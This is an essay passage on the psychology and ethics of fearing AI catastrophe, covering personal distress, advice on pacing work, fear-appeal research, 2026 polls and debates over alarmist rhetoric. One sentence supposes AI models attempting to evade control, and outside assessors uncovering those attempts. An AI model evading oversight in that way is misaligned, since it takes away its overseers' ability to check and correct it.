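*A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a student's reply to Carlsmith on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the harm that gut-level belief can do. About six months earlier, the student had come to believe on a gut level both that he would die one day and that AI might cause a catastrophe. He became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work, put off exams and ran his university group poorly. He also thought less clearly and cared more about saving himself than about helping others.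 The experience did lead him to examine his beliefs about AI more closely and form somewhat better views about AI safety, but he did not think this was worth the harm.

His experience can't show how common such harm is. He had a history of obsessive rumination and other difficulties at the time, and nobody can separate the effect of fearing AI from the effect of realising that he would die. He also says that he had always been good at acting on beliefs he did not feel, so he had less to gain from feeling them than most people. He advises some people to act on their estimate without trying to feel it, but he doesn't recommend that anyone change their beliefs for the sake of their mood.

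Carlsmith replied that how to handle one's feelings is a practical question, separate from what to believe, and his essay had briefly warned that making horrible things vivid is not always productive. People can get much of the benefit he describes without the dread. To correct the 18% in the GPT-6 example, a person has to estimate the risk in a world where the model exists, which they can do on paper by asking what evidence they would have and what they would conclude from it. Vivid imagining is worth trying mainly for people who have done this and still can't bring themselves to act, and even they should stop if it makes them less able to work.

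Other evidence of distress is also anecdotal. One person who replied to the student knew of others whose mental health had suffered after they absorbed pessimistic beliefs about AI. After METR's report, Kokotajlo wrote that he was scared, sad and angry. Anna Salamon, who has spent years around people working on AI risk, estimated that she had talked with a few hundred people who were coming to take such scenarios seriously. She guessed that the process often disrupted their lives more than losing a childhood religion would. Some stopped feeling entitled to rest or small pleasures, and one worried whether it was still acceptable to buy hot cocoa.

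These accounts show that some people in AI safety suffer, but not how common this is or whether it is more common than in other demanding jobs. People who feel fine have less reason to write about it, which would make distress look more common than it is. Those who feel worst may have left the field or kept quiet, which would make it look less common.

### Is the fear really about AI?

A writer known as Valentine offered a more radical explanation on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. He argued that for many readers, terror about AI works like an addiction. In his view, thinking about the end of the world distracts them from an older pain they find intolerable but doesn't deal with its cause, so they keep returning to the distraction. He told them to "get sober" by facing that pain until they no longer needed to escape it, and he saw basically no point in their working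 on AI risk until they could at least control the habit.

Some readers recognised themselves in the description. One thought the advice would have helped them greatly in the past, but still believed that AI might kill everyone. Others said that it did not fit them at all and that they feared AI anyway. The researcher Richard Ngo agreed that deep fear often leads to bad decisions but objected to making recovery a condition for useful work. People have probably done most of history's important work while still coming to terms with their emotions, and someone can get stuck in healing as well as in worrying.

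Ngo's objection seems right. Nor would Valentine's theory show that AI is safe, even if it were true of every frightened person.

People can still use the theory to examine their own fear. Someone whose terror moved from nuclear war to climate change to AI, and never eased when the news was good, has some reason to think it comes mostly from something other than these dangers. Seeing a doctor or talking to a friend might help them more than reading another forecast. Someone whose fear rises and falls with the evidence has less reason to suspect another source.

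Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky about extinction by AI, gave gentler advice. He noticed that many people seem to have an internal gauge of how grim the world is and feel obliged to keep it accurate. He argued that this can't work, because the gauge has perhaps a dozen settings and the world contains billions of people. An accurate gauge would either stay at its maximum for years or swing with distant events. Soares suggested growing grimmer when the task in front of you gets harder and relaxing when you have a chance to rest, so that you can enjoy a picnic while remaining determined to prevent a disaster.

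Fear can be fitting without being constant, so Soares is not recommending an inaccurate emotion. His advice can be hard to follow, though, because not everyone can change their mood by deciding to. It may help most with the guilt some people feel about already being cheerful.

### What to change in an emergency

People who think AI is an emergency also have to decide how far to rearrange their lives. Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, proposes two principles, one of which is to consider how long the emergency will last. Skipping sleep, meals and exercise, running up debts and calling in favours all give people more time or resources now but leave them with less later. Skipping a night's sleep may be sensible for someone who has five hours to finish something, but usually not for someone who has a year.

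Suppose working flat out raises a person's output by 40% for three months, after which exhaustion cuts it to half its normal level. At the end of three months they have done 4.2 months' worth of normal work, while a colleague working at a normal pace has done three. The colleague catches up after about five and a half months. If the first person stays exhausted, after two years they have done 14.7 months' worth and the colleague 24.

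Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the work will stop mattering after three months and an 80% chance that it will matter for two years. The steady worker can expect to do 19.8 months' worth of useful work, compared with 12.6 for the one who works flat out. Working flat out would be the better choice only if each month of work were worth more than 31 times as much in the short scenario as in the long one. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that even a substantial chance of a near deadline does not automatically justify exhausting oneself.

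Salamon's other principle is to consider how well people know what to do. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows they need money, and may reasonably take a dull job with long hours to earn it. When nobody understands the problem accurately, people do better to protect general resources such as health, friendships, curiosity and technical skill, because they don't yet know which they will need.

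In 2022, Salamon would not have been too surprised if the period of greatest AI risk was only a couple of years away, or more than thirty. Her advice to build long-term abilities depended less on the dates than on people lacking a clear picture of what to do, so news that AI is arriving sooner weakens her argument less than one might expect. But the advice does not apply to every task. For example, an engineer who knows exactly which security hole to close before next week's test should probably work late.

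Salamon thinks burnout is more common in AI safety than it should be. Several people told her they had lost the ability to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests, and she has seen others exhaust themselves in fairly arbitrary machine learning internships. She particularly dislikes people giving up on romance or children because of AI risk, but calls this the hardest of her opinions to justify. A reader of her essay added that emergencies can be attractive because every move seems forced, so nobody has to weigh awkward trade-offs. Feeling relieved by an emergency is therefore a reason to be suspicious.

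An emergency can also be a "wake-up call" that leads someone to drop pointless obligations and do what they care about. Salamon suggests distinguishing such a wake-up call from borrowing against the future by looking at the results. Someone who has woken up tends to exercise, study and try new things, while someone who is borrowing may rely on stimulants and have a house nobody would want to live in.

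### Plans for early and late arrival

thezvi proposes a test that combines well with Salamon's advice. A plan is bad if it assumes that nothing crucial will happen in 2027, and also bad if it assumes that everything will and has no fallback if it doesn't. He tells readers to be ready for serious disruption in 2027 and for a 2029 in which things look mostly normal.

Someone who starts an eight-year course of study and expects to contribute to AI safety only at the end fails the first part of the test. They could pass by choosing projects that produce something useful each year. Someone who spends their pension because they expect the world to end fails the second part. So does a safety organisation that spends all its money on a campaign in 2027, unless it has some way to continue in 2028.

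The test is too strict if it requires a plan to succeed on every timeline. No plan thezvi knows of would pass, because he says he has not seen one that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. A more reasonable test would require a plan to do some good if AI comes early and not ruin anyone if it comes late.

Preparing for more than one timeline also makes more sense for a person's whole life, or for a whole field, than for each project. One team can prepare emergency measures for 2027 while another does research that will take ten years. Each project would fail on one timeline, but together they cover both. A person can't divide their life that neatly, so they need enough savings and health to carry on if their main guess is wrong.

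If no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, people will also have to decide how to judge the forecasters. Suppose one forecaster had given a 40% chance of one appearing that year and another had given 2%. The first would have given the actual outcome 60% and the second 98%, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the second by about 62 to 38. In *AI #194*, thezvi likewise says that people who took the possibility seriously should lose some credibility, but not all of it. The first forecaster thought this outcome was more likely than not, and should have planned for it.

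## Does frightening people about AI help?

People who have concluded that AI is dangerous often want others to fear it too, as Rutger Bregman did when he called for panic. Whether frightening people helps depends partly on whether the aim is to persuade them or inform them. A message *persuades* people if it moves them towards the speaker's view, and *informs* them if it brings their beliefs closer to what the evidence supports.

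Suppose the evidence supports a 5% risk of catastrophe. A film that raises a viewer's estimate from 1% to 60% persuades them that AI is dangerous, but it also increases their error from four percentage points to 55. A dull lecture that lowers someone else's estimate from 60% to 10% leaves them less afraid and much better informed. Most research on frightening messages measures persuasion, usually about dangers such as smoking, where researchers already know which way people's views should change.

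### When does fear lead to action?

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to change belief or behaviour by describing a threat. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes work from 1953 in which Janis and Feshbach found that fear appeals can put people off, because anxious audiences may stop paying attention, turn against the speaker or play down the threat.

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a theory of how people respond to frightening messages, the *extended parallel process model*. People first judge whether a threat is serious and whether it could affect them. If so, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. Otherwise they try to control their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker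 is exaggerating.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, seems close to believing he can do nothing about AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), he says he can picture driverless trucks running day and night, and adds, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." If Witte is right, a more frightening description of AI would do little to make him act, but a believable account of what a truck driver could do might persuade him to.

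The largest test of such theories found fairly favourable results for fear appeals. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples containing 27,372 people. On average, people who saw the more frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations further in the recommended direction on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This effect is modest, since a random person who saw the more frightening message would score further in that direction than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time.

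Messages worked better if they told people that they could take the recommended action or that it would help. But messages without this reassurance did not backfire on average, so the evidence supports Witte's claim about action better than the one about avoidance. Avoidance may be rarer in experiments than in ordinary life, because participants usually read what researchers give them, while a frightened person at home can turn off the television.

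It is less clear that fear caused the effect. When a study included a group that saw no message, Tannenbaum and colleagues compared people shown a frightening message with that group, so some of the 0.29 may come from learning about the danger. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured how afraid people were. Comparisons of very frightening messages with moderately frightening ones only partly supported the idea that more fear works better.

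Other reviews are less encouraging. The University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* describes a 2013 meta-analysis of six studies, which found that threats had only a limited effect, and only on people who felt able to change. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 studies, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. But only one of those studies measured what people did, and in that study adding a fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

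Fear can also change beliefs that the speaker never meant to change. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which accurate pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened some people's false belief that vaccines cause autism.

### From vaccines to AI

If fear works best when people can do something effective about the danger, it should work less well for AI than for disease. People can protect themselves by getting a vaccine, and doctors know roughly how well it works. But writing to a legislator about AI barely changes the writer's own risk, and experts disagree about which laws would help.

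Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals were more effective at getting people to do something once than repeatedly. A frightening speech about AI might therefore get many people to sign a petition but few to spend years working on AI policy.

Climate change is a closer comparison than vaccination, because nobody can prevent it alone. In *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested messages about it in 63 countries. Gloomy messages made people more willing to share information on social media, but less willing to do a tedious task that would get real trees planted. The gloom may have discouraged them, or sharing may have made them feel they had already done their part. A campaign about AI that judged its success by how often people shared its videos could miss such an effect.

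Scientists have measured warming for decades, so a message that makes people more worried about climate change usually brings them closer to the evidence. But careful people disagree about the size of the risk from AI by a factor of a hundred or more, and a message about it could be equally persuasive whichever of them is right.

American voters show a wide gap between belief and action on AI risk. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27% thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Among those who expected extinction, more than nine in ten did not name AI.

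The "don't care" in the title is too harsh, because voters could name only two issues, and some may have chosen problems they thought politicians could solve. Others may have called extinction likely without quite believing it, as Joe Carlsmith once accepted the arguments and still expected life to go on as normal. None of these explanations suggests that a more frightening message was the main thing missing.

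### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people went to a public event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, talked for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and afterwards.

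Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The change was smaller than this suggests. People chose from seven ranges, so the median moved by one step, from "40–60%" to "60–80%". The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

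People who had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates the most, by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with three points for those who had heard a great deal. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, though ten people are too few to show much.

These respondents were not typical of the public. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and before it began 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them left because they found the talk unconvincing, the results overstate its effect.

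Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers just after hearing a talk about extinction. There was no comparison group, and nobody surveyed the audience again to see whether the change lasted. One of the two people reporting the results also gave the talk.

People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that these people had updated their beliefs. They probably meant what they answered, but a bad argument can make people more confident too, so the finding doesn't show that the audience left better informed. The study also can't separate the effect of fear from the effect of the arguments, because the survey did not ask how anyone felt.

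Researchers could run a better test by randomly assigning people to hear Soares, a well-prepared sceptic or both, and questioning them again a month later. If each speaker moved newcomers equally far in opposite directions, their views would mostly depend on which speaker they had heard. Researchers could also ask people to explain the best objection to their new view, since someone who can't has probably heard only one side.

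### Polls of the worried public

Three polls in the autumn of 2026 found widespread worry about AI.

| Poll | When | Who answered | Main results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | More than 2,000 people in each of six countries | 55–65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 45–51% favoured a pause |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days ending 20 September | 1,277 US adults | 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought a slowdown would be good |
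| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | US adults | 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about 80% thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control |

IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) lists the six countries as Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Among the American respondents, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). The Reuters/Ipsos results come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

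Polls like these measure how worried people are, not how dangerous AI is. Public First asked its questions within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when his warning was widely reported. According to the Romanian news site Digi24, people in all six countries tended to think that AI researchers who gave such warnings were sincere. Most respondents presumably had no separate evidence about extinction, so anyone who treats both the warnings and the polls as evidence of danger is counting the warnings twice.

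The answers are also hard to turn into probabilities. One person might call a 2% risk of extinction "moderate" because the outcome is so terrible, and another might use the same word for a 30% risk.

It isn't clear whether months of alarming news made Americans more worried. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% held that view in February, almost the same as the 64% in AP-NORC's October poll. But 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose an answer. Among Pew's respondents who gave a definite opinion, 75% said too quickly, so the two polls can't show whether concern rose or fell. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change within the margin of error.

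Worry about AI is not universal either. Positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Some people with positive feelings may also think AI could be dangerous, just as a person can enjoy driving while knowing that cars kill people.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told Politico that the six-country results fitted the usual pattern of panic about technology, with few bad effects today and a lot of fear about the future. Digi24 reports that he pointed out that in every country except Spain at least a third of people rarely or never used AI, and predicted that fear would ease as people gained experience with it. That may well happen, but years of helpful answers from a chatbot would not show people whether a much more capable system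 would stay under control.

Even if the public's estimates are badly wrong, its preferences matter because everybody would share the risk. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23% thought the opposite. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes Americans as wanting to slow AI down but not stop it. Politicians can reasonably give weight to such preferences without treating them as forecasts.

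### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think a warning about extinction can do harm even if people believe it, by distracting them from what AI is already doing. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future "AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* recounts.

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They accepted that a future system might wipe out humanity, but suspected that most signatories thought this would take a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. They argued that AI was already doing harm and seemed sure to worsen inequality and help power-hungry governments restrict freedom, and that people could start work on those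 problems immediately. They also feared that the industry leaders who had signed would gain power from the regulations they were proposing.

Part of this argument depends on extinction being a distant risk. Several careful forecasters now think AI could take over most AI research within a few years, so by the critics' own standard the risk has become more urgent since 2023. Another part of the argument, which doesn't depend on dates, is that a reckless or malicious person with AI's help could probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and sooner. Many Americans seem to agree. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but the computer scientist Brian O'Neill concluded from the results that people worried much more about humans using AI to hurt others.

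Researchers can test whether the public really gets distracted. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated different effects of AI.

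Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was only borderline significant after correcting for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where people in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

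This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It fits the AP-NORC poll, in which Americans were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. But people who rate each danger separately can worry more about all of them, while a parliamentary committee with time for one hearing has to choose between extinction and biased hiring software.

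Lazar and colleagues complained largely about such priorities and about who would gain from new rules, and the experiments tested neither. Testing them would require studying how legislators and regulators spend their time and money. Attention to one kind of harm may take less away from the other than critics fear, because some measures address both. For example, a law that gives outside assessors access to a company's models could help uncover both discrimination and the models' attempts to evade control.

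### The dispute at the United Nations

On 21 September 2026, about two weeks after Coxon resigned, several members of the UN's International Scientific Panel on AI criticised some people in the industry for describing the danger in "apocalyptic" terms. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports that Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, thought scientists should establish what they know and don't know, and called investing in fear "not that helpful". The journalist Maria Ressa complained that people had long talked as though either killer robots were coming or the risk didn't matter.

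Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, has argued for years that AI could cause a catastrophe, and he did not withdraw this at the UN. He wanted speakers to distinguish what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, where experts disagree. He warned that if one side shouts, the other can shout just as loudly, and he called for a rational worldwide discussion that would include both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

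Digi24 reports that several heads of AI companies had called for slower development, but that agreement in the United States broke down after President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax. People who had been frightened by the warnings without learning the reasons for them had little basis for judging whether he was right.

Bengio's advice has a drawback, because careful statements attract less attention. Few newspapers would have reported a resignation letter that listed its uncertainties. Barral's complaint about fear does not settle whether Coxon was wrong to speak as he did. His central claim was about what his colleagues believed, and some of them confirmed that they were worried. Describing that claim as apocalyptic does not show that it is false. Barral also works for a company that builds frontier models, so her view needs as much scrutiny as Coxon's.

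### Fair and unfair ways to frighten people

An accurate description of a 5% chance of human extinction will frighten some listeners, however gently the speaker puts it. Calling this manipulation would be strange, since a doctor who tells a patient about a dangerous tumour also causes fear. A speaker who stirs emotion respects the audience's judgement when the emotion comes from facts and reasons that people can examine, and when they can still reach a different conclusion.

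According to Digi24, Didier Coeurnelle, the Belgian coordinator of the campaign group PauseAI, argued that nobody would board a plane with a one in ten chance of exploding in mid-air, and that people are tolerating a risk like that from AI. His number came from Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%.

People who hear "10%" may think of it as "probably not", and the plane comparison can remind them how large that risk is when the outcome is death. People often neglect probabilities or fail to feel the scale of a disaster, so a vivid image can correct their judgement, though it can also distort it.

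But the comparison leaves out important differences. Unlike a crash rate based on past flights, the 10% is one researcher's judgement about something that has never happened. A long halt to AI might also delay cures for people who are already ill, which is a greater loss than a missed holiday. Coeurnelle could make the comparison more accurate by saying that one engineer who helped build the plane thinks there is a 10% chance it will explode, that other engineers put the chance far below 1%, and that some of the passengers are flying to a hospital. Many people would still refuse to board, but they would be making an informed decision.

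Campaigners can argue for a good policy without exaggerating the risk, though some may think exaggeration is justified if it wins support. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% risk and a campaign persuades people that it is 60%. If the policy is worthwhile at 5%, people could support it without being misled. If it is worthwhile only above 50%, the campaign has persuaded them to support a policy that isn't worthwhile. The harder case is when the policy is worthwhile at 5% but people ignore it because the risk seems too small to care about. A speaker can then describe the outcome more vividly, or explain why a small chance of it matters, without claiming that it is more likely than the evidence suggests.

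Exaggeration can also make people doubt later warnings. If speakers say everyone will die by 2030 and nothing happens, people may be slower to believe a better-supported warning in 2031. Someone who sincerely expects a catastrophe by 2030 should say so, but can add how confident they are and what would change their mind.

Campaigners also have a motive to exaggerate how well the remedy works, because fear works better when people believe they can do something effective. Telling parents that one email will protect their children might produce a lot of emails, but the claim would be false. A campaigner could truthfully say that one email takes five minutes and will almost certainly change nothing by itself, but that enough of them might help to pass a law requiring outside tests.
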